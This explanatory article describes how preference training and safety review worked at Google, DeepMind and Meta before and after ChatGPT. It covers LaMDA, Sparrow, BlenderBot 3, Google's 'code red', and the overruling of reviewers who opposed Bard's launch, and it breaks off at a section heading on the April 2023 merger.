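# How Google and Meta reorganized chatbot training after ChatGPT, and what it did to safety researchers' role

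## What is preference training, and who did it before ChatGPT?

OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 led Google and Meta to reorganize the teams that build their chat models. Google's management declared a "code red", launched a chatbot called Bard, and in April 2023 merged Google Research's Brain team with DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had run as a separate business. Meta created a product group for generative AI in February 2023, and that group took over the Llama language models, which had started in a research lab. The common summary that chat training "moved into product groups" fits Meta in 2023 well but Google only in part, because Google later moved its chatbot team into its research lab.

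Developing a chatbot involves three jobs that are easy to confuse: training the model, writing the safety rules that the training follows, and deciding whether to release it to the public. In 2022, before ChatGPT, Google, DeepMind and Meta each divided these jobs differently, and safety researchers did not hold all three at any of them.

### From raw text to a chat model

A large language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, engineers feed it an enormous amount of writing and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next word or word fragment. The resulting model can continue any passage, but it isn't reliably useful. Given a question, it might answer, add more questions, or continue in the tone of an angry forum post. Post-training is everything engineers then do to turn this model into an assistant.

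Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to prompts such as "What's the best way to clean a smelly bathroom drain?", and engineers train the model to imitate them. This works, but good answers take a long time to write, and they don't show the model what makes a bad answer bad.

Preference training supplies that contrast. Suppose the model drafts two answers to the drain question. Answer A recommends bleach followed by vinegar for extra strength. Answer B recommends baking soda, vinegar and hot water, and warns against adding bleach because bleach and vinegar together give off chlorine gas. A paid rater picks the better answer. Engineers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer. The usual formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater would prefer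 one answer to the other.

Next, the chat model writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the chat model towards answers that score well. Engineers normally add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because without it the chat model can collapse into a single high-scoring reply. The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A simpler method, which researchers call reranking, leaves the chat model unchanged. The chat model drafts several answers, and the user sees the one the reward model scores highest.

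RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior, then trained the agent on those choices instead of a hand-written score. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it some complex new behaviors. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI or DeepMind, wanted a way to communicate complicated goals to AI systems and to make human oversight practical by reducing the time it takes. Both are central concerns of alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI later applied the technique to language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

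### Where a safety judgement enters

Nothing in this procedure is specific to safety. The reward model learns whatever preferences the raters showed, and a rater who has never heard of chlorine gas may well choose answer A because it is short and sounds confident. Safety depends on particular decisions, which different people may make.

Raters can compare a dangerous answer with a careful one only if someone has chosen prompts that draw out dangerous answers, such as hazardous chemistry advice. Teams therefore deliberately try to provoke harmful output, a practice known as red teaming, and can add the results to the training data. The people who write the raters' guidelines might also tell raters to reject any answer that could injure the reader, or ask them a separate question about safety.

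The engineers decide what goes into the reward. They can leave safety inside one overall preference score, or train a separate safety score and choose how much it counts. If safety counts for too little, the confident bleach answer can still get the highest reward, but too much weight on safety may lead the model to decline to discuss drains at all, an error called a false refusal.

The release decision comes after all this. Reviewers can hold back a finished system or return it for more work without having done any of the training themselves.

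### LaMDA and its crowdworkers' labels

Google's best-known chat model of the period was LaMDA. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) pretrained it on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text, and the largest version had 137 billion parameters.

Google's researchers began the safety work by writing a list of rules that LaMDA's replies should never break, following the AI Principles, the company's 2018 ethical charter. The list covers content that risks harm (from self-harm to investment advice), content that treats people unjustly on grounds such as race, disability or caste, and misinformation. Crowdworkers and Google employees then held about 8,000 conversations with the model. Some were natural, some touched on sensitive topics, and in some the participants tried to provoke a violation. Three other crowdworkers checked each reply against the rules, and a reply counted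 as safe if at least two cleared it on every rule. Of 48,348 labeled replies, 41,810 counted as safe.

Google's engineers used these labels to fine-tune LaMDA to predict the ratings itself. It could then draft several replies, discard any whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, and rank the rest for quality. Making sense counted three times as much in the ranking as being specific or being interesting. The engineers also used these predictions to score 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining data, kept the 800,000 that scored well, and trained LaMDA to produce replies like those.

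A LaMDA rater would have seen the bleach answer alone and marked it unsafe, without being asked whether it was better or worse than the baking soda answer. LaMDA used a learned classifier to score its answers, but its training included no comparisons between answers and no reinforcement learning, so it falls short of preference training in the full sense. Making the model larger did little for safety without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the raters' labels improved safety a good deal, though not to the level of replies that crowdworkers wrote. Thoppilan and colleagues list as a limitation that they merged all the rules into one safety score, which would leave anyone setting policy little room to weigh one rule against another.

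The paper lists its sixty authors without roles, but their earlier publications give a fair idea of their fields. Romal Thoppilan, Jamie Hall, Apoorv Kulshreshtha and Quoc Le had all worked on Meena, Google's earlier chatbot, and Noam Shazeer had co-written the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Ben Hutchinson and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran had published on detecting social bias in language models, and Lora Aroyo on what disagreement among crowdworkers means. Marian Croak, another author, is listed in Croak and Gennai (2023), in *Responsible AI*, as vice president for Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology. Chatbot engineers and responsible AI researchers clearly worked on LaMDA together, but it is impossible to tell from the names alone which of them drafted the rules and which ran the training.

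### Sparrow and its two kinds of judgement

DeepMind came much closer to the recipe described above. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, September 2022) presented Sparrow, a chatbot for factual questions, two months before ChatGPT. Sparrow was built on DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla, and its training included comparisons, reward models, SFT and reinforcement learning.

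Raters did two tasks. In one, they read an unfinished conversation and chose the best of several next replies. In the other, they received a single rule, such as the ban on threatening statements or the ban on financial advice, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then reported whether they had succeeded. DeepMind's researchers took the 23 rules from published work on the harms of language models, and consulted an in-house legal expert on the ones about medical, legal and financial advice.

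Raters agreed more when asked about one rule at a time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.53 when judging specific harms and 0.37 when judging harm in general in the same dialogues. A classifier trained to check individual rules also beat a general safe-or-unsafe classifier, scoring 0.85 against 0.77 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5.

The researchers used data from the two tasks to train two kinds of reward model. One predicted which reply raters would prefer, and the other estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule. During reinforcement learning, the researchers put both scores on a common scale and added them, with small extra rewards for valid and concise replies. They trained Sparrow on questions from a dataset, fragments of human conversations (including hostile ones), attacks written by another language model, and conversations with itself.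 Sparrow could also run a Google search and show the user a passage as evidence. The best version generated eight replies each time and used the reward models to select one.

Raters judged Sparrow's evidence-backed answers plausible and supported 78% of the time. People trying to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. The researchers also ran an experiment with parts of the training switched off. Training on the preference score alone made the model much more popular with raters but also made it break more rules. Adding either the rule score or hostile conversations reduced violations. Adding both gave the lowest rate, and raters still clearly preferred the result to the untrained baseline. In this system, at least, safety came from the rule score and the hostile conversations, which somebody had to decide on, design and pay for, rather than from preference training itself.

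Sparrow still did no better than its baselines on the rules about stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had collected less data on those rules, to protect the raters' well-being, and partly because the model often found web pages that supported a bad answer. Another suspected cause is that many of the people who compared replies had never done the rule task, so they may have picked rule-breaking replies without noticing.

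Reinforcement learning also increased bias on ambiguous questions from a test of social bias. The average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 means an even balance and 1 means that the model always gives the stereotyped answer. Much of the rise seems to have come from the trained model answering "I don't know" less often. No rule about single replies could have caught this, since the bias shows only across many replies.

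Amelia Glaese and colleagues list in unusual detail who did each task on Sparrow. Glaese and Nat McAleese were the technical leads, and they built the reinforcement learning with Vlad Firoiu, Maribeth Rauh, John Aslanides and Po-Sen Huang. Maja Trebacz and McAleese led the work on the preference reward model, and Glaese, McAleese and Aslanides built the one for rules. A "sociotechnical" group curated the rules: Laura Weidinger, William Isaac, Lisa Anne Hendricks, John Mellor, Rauh and Iason Gabriel. Only Rauh was in that group and also built the reinforcement learning, although Weidinger and Mellor helped design the experiments with raters.

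So even in a project with "alignment" in its title, the people who wrote the rules were mostly not the people who trained the model, though they were close colleagues. Hendricks was one of three supervisors, alongside McAleese and Geoffrey Irving. Irving had co-written a 2018 proposal to have AI systems debate each other so that humans could judge them better. Glaese and colleagues chose dialogue partly to build experience for their longer-term aim of using conversation with AI systems to help people supervise them. They also cautioned that their rules would need to be expanded a lot before any real-world use.

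### BlenderBot 3 and the open demo

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States on a public website in August 2022. The chatbot's largest version was fine-tuned from OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters that Meta had already shared with researchers.

Meta's team trained BlenderBot 3 entirely with supervised learning. They fine-tuned it on a large collection of dialogue datasets, one of which teaches a chatbot to recover gracefully after saying something offensive. When an earlier bot had made a poor web search or written a poor reply, a crowdworker supplied a better one, and the new model learned to imitate it. Glaese and colleagues point out that the BlenderBot 3 and LaMDA teams did not collect preference ratings between replies or use reinforcement learning.

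Much of the safety system was separate from the chat model. A classifier and a list of keywords screened both the user's message and the bot's draft, and if either looked unsafe, the bot changed the subject. Self-harm and some medical topics triggered prepared messages. Users could give any reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down with a reason, and the researchers planned to train later versions on that feedback.

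Users flagged 0.16% of the largest version's 9,197 messages as rude or inappropriate. The figure is low, but it comes from an early, lightly advertised trial and counts only messages that users chose to flag. The users' own messages were worse. In a sample from the smallest version's trial, crowdworkers judged 31% of user messages to be bad, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. A chatbot that learns from the public therefore risks learning from trolls, a risk that is much smaller with paid, instructed raters. In a companion study, half of the simulated users gave malicious feedback, and a safety classifier trained on all the users' feedback made errors 31% of the time. Filtering out suspicious users and examples cut the error rate to 12%.

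At Meta, largely the same people worked on dialogue and safety. *BlenderBot 3* does not state the roles of its eighteen authors, but Jing Xu, Da Ju, Y-Lan Boureau and Jason Weston had earlier written a study of safety methods for chatbots with their colleague Emily Dinan. Megan Ung had worked on the dataset about recovering from offensive remarks, and Eric Smith on a measure of demographic bias. Dinan is not an author of the paper, but its authors thank her for advice on safety and the release. Following a framework for release decisions that she and others had published in 2021, they offered the smaller versions for open download and the largest only on request. The group that trained the model also built its safeguards and argued for releasing it.

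### Four kinds of safety staff, and where they sat

"Safety" covered several occupations in 2022. Alignment researchers look for ways to make models do what people intend, and Sparrow was one such project. Responsible AI researchers study harms such as bias and exclusion, and how to measure them. Release reviewers work outside the development team and assess whether a product is safe and fair enough to launch. Trust-and-safety staff write content policies and act against abuse in products already in use.

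Some people moved between these jobs. Jen Gennai, who founded Google's release review team in 2018, had earlier led user research in Trust and Safety, according to the company's profile *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. But the jobs carried different powers, and a responsible AI researcher could show that a model was biased and still have no say over its launch.

At the end of 2022, Google Brain was a team inside Google Research, which also included Croak's center for responsible AI. DeepMind was a separate Alphabet company with its own chat research and its own ethics researchers. Alphabet had two independent efforts to make chatbots safer, and only DeepMind's used full preference training.

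The release reviewers belonged to neither laboratory. Gennai's team, Responsible Innovation, moved in 2022 into the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). Its reviewers came from fields that included philosophy, human rights, linguistics, law, and trust and safety. They could approve a launch, approve it with recommendations, or call for a broader rework. Google's undated outline of the procedure, *The AI Principles Review Process*, describes reviewers as also deciding whether the company should pursue an application at all. The team carried out hundreds of reviews in 2022, and LaMDA alone went through eleven. The reviewers approved most projects on condition that the project teams applied their suggestions.

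Such a review changed how Google handled Imagen, its model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Reviewers saw that pictures of people could lead to deepfakes and demeaning stereotypes, and Google at first blocked such pictures even in internal tests. Employees complained because rival models allowed them. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces, showed that an existing classifier could pick out the photorealistic ones, and narrowed the ban to those. Google still didn't release Imagen to the public that year, citing biases found in its own tests.

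This is Google's account of itself, and Blake Lemoine, then a Google engineer, gave a less flattering one. He told Tech Brew (2022) that the company was heading in the right direction on AI ethics, but that teams that actively sought ethics reviews, such as YouTube and Safe Search, were exceptions. Google's own documents mostly describe teams requesting reviews, which is a weaker safeguard than requiring every launch to pass one. The code red put this system under pressure within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

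Meta had already reorganized by then. According to the news item *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, until June 2022 a single division, Meta AI, managed the Responsible AI team, the teams that built AI for products, and the research lab FAIR. On June 2 Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, broke the division up. Meta (2022) announced that the product teams would move to product engineering and to Reality Labs, the group that makes its virtual and augmented reality devices. FAIR became part of Reality Labs' research arm with its mission unchanged, and Responsible AI joined a team called Social Impact. Bosworth's reason was that research from a central AI organization was not fully reaching products. Jerome Pesenti, who had run the division and helped plan its breakup, left the company. *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (Axios, 2022) reports that Meta, like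 Google and Microsoft, wanted AI used throughout the business and not "locked away in research units".

In September Meta also dissolved its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers and ethics specialists who had advised product teams on possible harms since 2018. The team was unrelated to Google's reviewers of the same name and separate from Meta's Responsible AI team, which Meta kept. Fortune (2022) reported that most members would get other roles at the company, though Meta did not guarantee everyone a job.

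Meta therefore began moving AI staff closer to products about half a year before ChatGPT. The change did not yet extend to training chat models, since FAIR kept its charter of fundamental research and open science. But FAIR's researchers and the Responsible AI team now reported to different parts of the company.

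## What did Google's "code red" do to safety review before Bard's release?

In 2020, Google announced a chatbot called Meena, a predecessor of LaMDA, but then decided that releasing it was too risky, according to three people who spoke to The New York Times for an April 2023 article. Communications Today republished the article as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. In March 2023, two of Google's reviewers recommended blocking Bard, but the company released it later that month.

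In the few months between ChatGPT's release and Bard's, Google sped up its reviews of AI products and planned to accept more risk. These reviews were about whether a product could launch, so even the power to veto Bard's release would not have let reviewers choose its training examples.

### The code red and "Apprentice Bard"

In December 2022 Grant and Metz, who had obtained a memo and an audio recording, reported in The New York Times that ChatGPT had led Google's management to declare a "code red". Chatbots could hurt Google's digital ad sales, which brought in more than 80% of its revenue, because a person who gets a full answer has little reason to click on an ad. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, was redirecting the work of many groups, and the company was reassigning teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI products. The push was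 to run until a company conference expected in May.

Including Trust and Safety staff on the development team could have helped Bard, because they know how users abuse products. It also made some of the company's safety staff responsible for delivering a launch.

Pichai later denied issuing the code red himself. In *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), a Hard Fork podcast interview recorded shortly after Bard's release, he said he had asked teams to move with urgency and that other people had probably sent emails announcing a code red. The distinction probably mattered little to staff. Casey Newton, one of the podcast's hosts, understood that many employees' promotions and bonuses now depended on meeting an AI-related goal. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, described the code red as an instruction to add generative AI, within months, to every major Google service with more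 than a billion users.

Tabahriti reports in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* that Pichai asked the two founders for help; they had left their daily roles in 2019 but remained on Alphabet's board. Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* quotes a January 2023 New York Times report that the pair met several times with executives in December and reviewed the company's AI product strategy. Pichai told Hard Fork that Brin had also been spending time with the engineers.

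Much of the work fell to LaMDA's developers, whom managers told in a memo to put a response to ChatGPT ahead of their other projects, according to CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors* (2023). By late January employees were testing and giving feedback on Apprentice Bard, a chatbot that used LaMDA's technology. Its answers could include recent events, which ChatGPT's could not at the time. One tester asked whether Google, which had just laid off 12,000 people, would lay off more. Apprentice Bard replied confidently, but without a good basis, that another round in 2023 was unlikely because the company was doing well financially.

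Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had told staff at a recent meeting that Google was moving more conservatively than a small startup because wrong answers carried far more "reputational risk" for it. Dean was talking about harm to Google, which overlaps only partly with harm to users. A company concerned about its reputation will worry about a chatbot's mistakes, but it may worry even more about looking slow.

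Google confirmed Bard's existence on February 6. In a memo, Pichai asked all staff to test the chatbot and likened the effort to an internal hackathon (Chandler, 2023, *Google CEO wants all staff to test Bard, the ChatGPT competitor*). In its first public demonstration, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first image of a planet outside the solar system, which the Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken in 2004. Alphabet's shares fell sharply. At a staff meeting in early March, an employee called the demonstration demoralizing and asked what had really happened (Fortune, 2023). In April, Pichai acknowledged that nobody in the field had yet solved the problem of models producing plausible falsehoods (Fortune, 2023).

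Employees who tested Bard found more serious mistakes. Bloomberg reported them in April 2023, drawing on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers (republished in Insurance Journal as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, 2023). One tester wrote that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would end in a crash. Another said its scuba diving answers would probably cause serious injury or death. A third called it "a pathological liar". In February an employee posted in an internal group that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the post, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong on simple facts.

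These anecdotes don't show how often Bard gave dangerous advice, or whether it did so more often than ChatGPT. Companies ask staff to test products in order to find failures. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had run enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Still, the diving and flying answers, like the advice to mix bleach and vinegar, sounded helpful and could kill someone who followed them.

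### A voluntary system on a fast track

Formally, Google's release review had three levels, according to 9to5Google. The Responsible Innovation team, led by Jen Gennai, ran daily operations and made the first assessment. Senior experts from across Alphabet gave technical and practical advice, and a council of senior executives handled the most difficult cases. According to Google's outline, the council also decides cases that might affect several products, and its decisions can become precedents.

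Two employees told Bloomberg that Google's reviews of products and features were almost entirely voluntary. The exceptions were research papers, a separate process in Google's cloud business, and sensitive subjects such as biometrics, identity and children, which Gennai's team had to examine. Other teams could ask for advice, and some did. Blake Lemoine's 2022 account agrees with this. Google's *AI Governance reviews and operations* makes the reviews sound mandatory, because it describes a central team dedicated to ethical reviews of new AI before launch.

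A former employee gave an even less favorable account in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, saying that teams could refuse when reviewers asked them to test a product for fairness. The source also said that requests for review arrived through an online form, that reviewers had no deadline unless someone mentioned a launch, and that many reviewers had no technical background. Google replied that these were old claims from a single former employee and misrepresented how it launches AI products. The claim that teams could refuse fits what others told Bloomberg, but the remaining claims rest on this one anonymous source.

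Google had never had a universal safeguard, so the code red put pressure on a partial system that worked best when product teams wanted its help.

The New York Times report on the founders' meetings also described an internal presentation on how Google would speed up approvals. The company had created a fast track called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check technology for fairness and ethics to approve AI products more quickly. Google also planned to let teams developing AI conduct their own reviews and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept in a release.

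The fast track is the easiest of these measures to defend. If a review takes two days of work but spends five weeks waiting in someone's inbox, removing the wait doesn't reduce safety. Pichai gave roughly this defense when Newton asked him about the Green Lane. He said bottlenecks can form when many parts of a large company are moving at once, and that Google was trying to be efficient while keeping its commitment to privacy, safety and responsible AI. He added that Google could have brought some products to market sooner and had chosen to take its time. The defense fails if reviewers get less time for the work itself, or if they are pushed to approve products rather than only to decide sooner.

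Self-review is harder to justify because a development team wants to launch its model, although it also knows the model best and may spot problems that an outsider would miss. If Newton was right about promotions and bonuses, some teams would have been reviewing products that their own pay depended on. Bard did go to outside reviewers, so the plan for self-review does not explain its release.

Google surely used "recalibrate" to mean accepting more risk. The word could also mean accepting less, but a company trying to release products faster has no need to announce that. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that it obviously meant "increase", and added that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models grew more powerful. As a competitor, Altman had an interest in making Google look reckless.

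Once ChatGPT was out, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told a meeting of the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives from research and safety, that Pichai was pushing hard to release the company's AI. Gennai attended and later described the meeting to her staff, in a recording that The New York Times reviewed. She summarized Walker's message as "This is the company priority", followed by a request to raise concerns and get in line. Walker told the executives to fast-track AI projects. Gennai said some of them answered that they would maintain safety standards.

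Walker was also president of global affairs, the division that contained the compliance office where Gennai's team worked. Because the team worked apart from the engineers building Bard, it was somewhat independent of them, but not of Walker, who was urging Bard's release.

In December, Gennai called a meeting of the Responsible Innovation team and suggested that it might have to accept compromises to get products out faster, according to Bloomberg. Google scores its products in several categories to judge whether they are ready for the public. Engineers would still have to reach 100% in some, including child safety. For fairness, the company's term for reducing bias, Gennai thought that "80, 85 percent, or something" could be enough, rather than 99%.

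Bloomberg does not explain how Google calculates these scores, so it is hard to know how large a concession this was. If a fairness score were the share of test questions a product answers without bias, moving from 99% to 80% would raise failures from 1 in 100 to 20 in 100. If it were the share of checklist items completed, the missing items might be trivial or might include the most important test. Gennai was also speaking loosely, and Bloomberg does not report that her figures became a formal rule.

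A lower bar for fairness also had little to do with the worst complaints about Bard, such as those about its diving advice, which was equally bad for all users. The two reviewers who opposed its launch believed that it made inaccurate and dangerous statements, which a high fairness score would not have fixed.

Current and former workers told Bloomberg that by spring, Google had instructed staff responsible for the safety and ethics of new products not to get in the way of generative AI tools or try to kill them. Google had promised in 2021 to double its AI ethics team, but the responsible AI team lost at least three people in the January 2023 layoffs, including its head of governance and programs. Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that apply its AI Principles.

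### The dispute over Bard's risk evaluation

Gennai's team had already recorded its concerns that chatbots in general could give false information, hurt users who became emotionally attached to them, and enable mass harassment online. In March, two of the team's reviewers submitted their evaluation of Bard. They believed it was not ready despite its safeguards and recommended blocking its release, two people familiar with the process told The New York Times.

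Gennai then changed the document. According to the same two people, she took out the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled an evaluation that found Bard was not ready because it could cause harm.

Gennai disputes how her actions have been interpreted. She told The New York Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and "actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She told Bloomberg in a statement that the decision had not been hers alone. She had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the resulting analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business. They approved a limited experimental launch, on condition that pretraining continued and that Bard had stronger guardrails and suitable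 disclaimers.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Gennai could have added risks to the list while describing some of them as less severe, but outsiders can't check because neither news organization published the document. She also doesn't deny removing the recommendation, but argues that it should never have been there.

Google's own outline of the review process gives that defense limited support. It describes reviewers as deciding whether to pursue an application, which is what the two reviewers tried to do. But it also sends cases that might affect several products to a council of senior executives, and Google planned to put this technology into many of its products. Gennai had good reason to say that the final decision belonged to people above her team. That was not a reason for them to decide without the reviewers' advice, though, since they could read a recommendation and still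 reject it.

The most important unanswered question is whether the leaders knew that two reviewers had advised against the launch. They may have weighed that advice and overridden it, as executives are entitled to do, or they may have seen only Gennai's version and approved Bard without knowing how strongly its reviewers objected. Bloomberg does not name the leaders, so it is also unclear whether any of them had been at Walker's meeting.

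Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive the shortcomings of new products if the company called them experiments. By Gennai's account, the label also narrowed what reviewers could say about Bard. This leaves a gap in the safeguard, because the company chooses what to call an experiment, and a chatbot's bad advice is just as dangerous to someone who has been told it is experimental.

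Google released Bard to some users on March 21. The company told The New York Times that it had limited the release because of its internal debates, and the launch was cautious in some ways. Pichai told Hard Fork that Google had used a small, efficient version of LaMDA and held back its more capable models until it was sure it could handle them. He compared Bard to "a souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars. He also argued that a company needs feedback from real users to improve a model and build its safety systems. But a smaller model does not guarantee safer advice, and Pichai was already promising an upgrade within days.

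The review probably affected Bard by helping to limit who could use it and to determine what protections and warnings came with it. The leaders' condition about pretraining also shows how a review can influence earlier stages of development. But the reviewers could only ask for changes, and the developers decided how to make them. The reviewers had a say in Bard's release, though their superiors overrode them, and they had no comparable role in its training.

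### What became of the reviewers

The Responsible Innovation team conducted more than 500 reviews in 2023, including Bard's, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. In January 2024, Gennai suddenly left as the team's director. Her LinkedIn profile then listed her as an adviser on AI ethics and compliance at Google, which colleagues took as a sign that she would soon leave the company. Sara Tangdall, another influential member, left the team the same month, according to BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*.

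Google then split the team of about 30 people. Around 90% moved to Trust and Safety, which would have left about three people in the original team. Trust and Safety was also part of global affairs, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, so the reviewers who moved still worked in Walker's division. A Google spokesperson said the team's work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details. That same month, Pichai had put responsible AI development at the top of Google's priorities for 2024, and some employees doubted that the company could meet that commitment.

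A reasonable argument for the move is that reviewers who work beside Trust and Safety staff can learn from what goes wrong after a launch. The risk is that reviewing new AI becomes one of many duties in a large operational department. The old team's job was to check products against the AI Principles, and outsiders could at least see when it shrank.

Google continued its reviews. Its annual report on responsible AI, Google (2024), signed by Laurie Richardson, the vice president for Trust and Safety, describes a "Govern" phase of risk assessment and testing. The next report, Google (2025), describes checks before and after launch, with requirements for both models and the applications built on them, help in reducing risks, and reviews by leaders. Requirements for models could be a real improvement on a voluntary system, because one weak model can cause problems in dozens of products. Their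 value depends on whether anyone outside the development team can enforce them.

The former employee who spoke to Fox Business said that before the reorganization, reviewers asked how a model might affect its users, and afterward they asked what risk it posed to Google's business. Google has rejected the source's account, which includes this claim, and no other former reviewer has confirmed it in print. The 2025 report describes the requirements as focusing on safety, privacy and security, which matter to users as well as to the company. The report doesn't list fairness, but it summarizes the requirements in only one sentence, so the omission is weak evidence that Google had stopped checking for it.

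In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving more of its AI safety staff into global affairs. An AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people would transfer there from Google DeepMind, which was formed in the 2023 merger, and would be closer to Google's lobbying and public policy staff. Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reported a fear that the team would lose access, which isn't guaranteed to an office outside the laboratory.

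## Which part of Google trained Bard and Gemini to chat?

Google first ran Bard from a product organization. Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Google Assistant, also took charge of Bard, and her staff worked with Google Research to turn a language model into a public chatbot. Google renamed the chatbot Gemini in February 2024 and moved Hsiao's team into its research lab, Google DeepMind, that October. The chatbot team therefore went from product to research, the opposite of what the common summary suggests.

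### Bard and the Assistant organization

Hsiao's unit belonged to Knowledge & Information, the division led by Prabhakar Raghavan that also ran Search, Ads and Maps. The language model came from Google Research, where managers had sent the LaMDA team a memo telling them to prioritize a response to ChatGPT. In the same memo, they warned some of the team to stop attending unrelated meetings, according to CNBC. Google's cloud unit had its own code red project, called Atlas.

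Google teams compared a test version of LaMDA with ChatGPT by giving both the same prompts. In one riddle, three women are in a room, two of them have just given birth, and the babies' fathers walk in. LaMDA correctly counted seven people, while ChatGPT counted five. Google staff also noted internally, with some amazement, that ChatGPT would pass the company's interview for an L3 coding job. Engineers can use such comparisons to find a model's weaknesses, but CNBC does not report that Google's teams used them for preference training.

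In late March 2023, about a week after Bard's release, CNBC reported on a memo in which Hsiao reorganized the Assistant unit around the chatbot. Amar Subramanya, a vice president of engineering for Assistant, would lead engineering for Bard, and Peeyush Ranjan would take over engineering for Assistant. Bard's engineering chief came from a consumer product, but Google Research remained closely involved. Eli Collins, one of its vice presidents, had signed the announcement of Bard's release with Hsiao.

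### Rewrites, raters and a new base model

Google employees wrote some of Bard's training data. In February 2023, CNBC reported that Raghavan had asked staff to rewrite Bard's bad answers on subjects they knew well, telling them that the chatbot learned best from examples. Engineers could use the rewrites for supervised fine-tuning.

In the request, Google told employees to write politely and informally, in the first person and in a neutral tone without opinions. It also told them to avoid assumptions based on race, religion, politics and similar traits, and not to present Bard as a person with feelings. If Bard gave legal, medical or financial advice, or wrote something hateful, employees were to give the answer a thumbs down and leave the rewriting to the Bard team. So the most sensitive corrections went to specialists, or at least to people with more detailed instructions, whom CNBC did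 not identify.

James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society, described the rest of the process in *An overview of Bard* (2023). When a user asked a question, Bard drafted several answers, checked them against safety limits and ranked the remaining ones by quality. LaMDA had worked in much the same way. Trained reviewers also assessed answers flagged as poor, inaccurate or harmful, and wrote better ones that followed Google's policies. Google fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers, then used RLHF to improve it further.

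By Google's account, Bard received the full preference training that LaMDA had lacked. Manyika gave no figures for the number of comparisons Google collected or the weight given to safety in the reward, and did not name the team that ran the reinforcement learning.

Many of the raters worked for outside companies. Bloomberg reported in July 2023, from internal documents and interviews with raters, that contractors at Appen and Accenture were reviewing Bard's answers for as little as $14 an hour, and that some tasks had a three-minute limit. Under the guidelines, raters were to consider whether an answer was specific, current and coherent, and to check it for harmful or misleading content. They were to identify misleading content from what they already knew or a quick web search, and they did not need to check facts rigorously when judging helpfulness. One worked example treated a wrong release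 date for a Michael Jackson film as a minor error in an otherwise helpful answer.

Raters used the same few minutes and the same quick search for questions about medicines as for film dates. That is sensible for a film date, but a single wrong number matters far more in an answer about medicines. One Appen rater, Ed Stackhouse, wrote to Congress in May that the pace could make Bard faulty and dangerous. A reward model trained on rushed ratings would repeat the errors that raters had no time to find. Google told Bloomberg that the suppliers employed these workers and were responsible for their pay and conditions.

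Neither Google nor the reporters identified who wrote or approved the raters' guidelines. Several parts of the company had suitable staff: Hsiao's unit, the responsible AI researchers in Google Research, Trust and Safety, and the Search teams that had used contract raters for years. It is also unclear how many of the contractors' ratings Google used to train a reward model and how many it used only to measure quality. These gaps matter because the guidelines included value judgments, such as how neutral a chatbot should be and how heavily to penalize factual errors. The public knows roughly what raters were told, but not whether any safety researcher helped decide it.

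At its annual developer conference in May 2023, Google announced that Bard had switched from LaMDA to PaLM 2, a newer and more capable language model. After such a switch, engineers must repeat much of the post-training. They can reuse the rewritten answers and raters' choices, which are only text and labels, but not the adjustments they made to the old model's parameters. The new model may also make different mistakes, so raters need to see fresh answers. A chatbot team that doesn't build its own language model depends on another team's schedule and has to repeat this work for each new model.

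### The merger of April 2023

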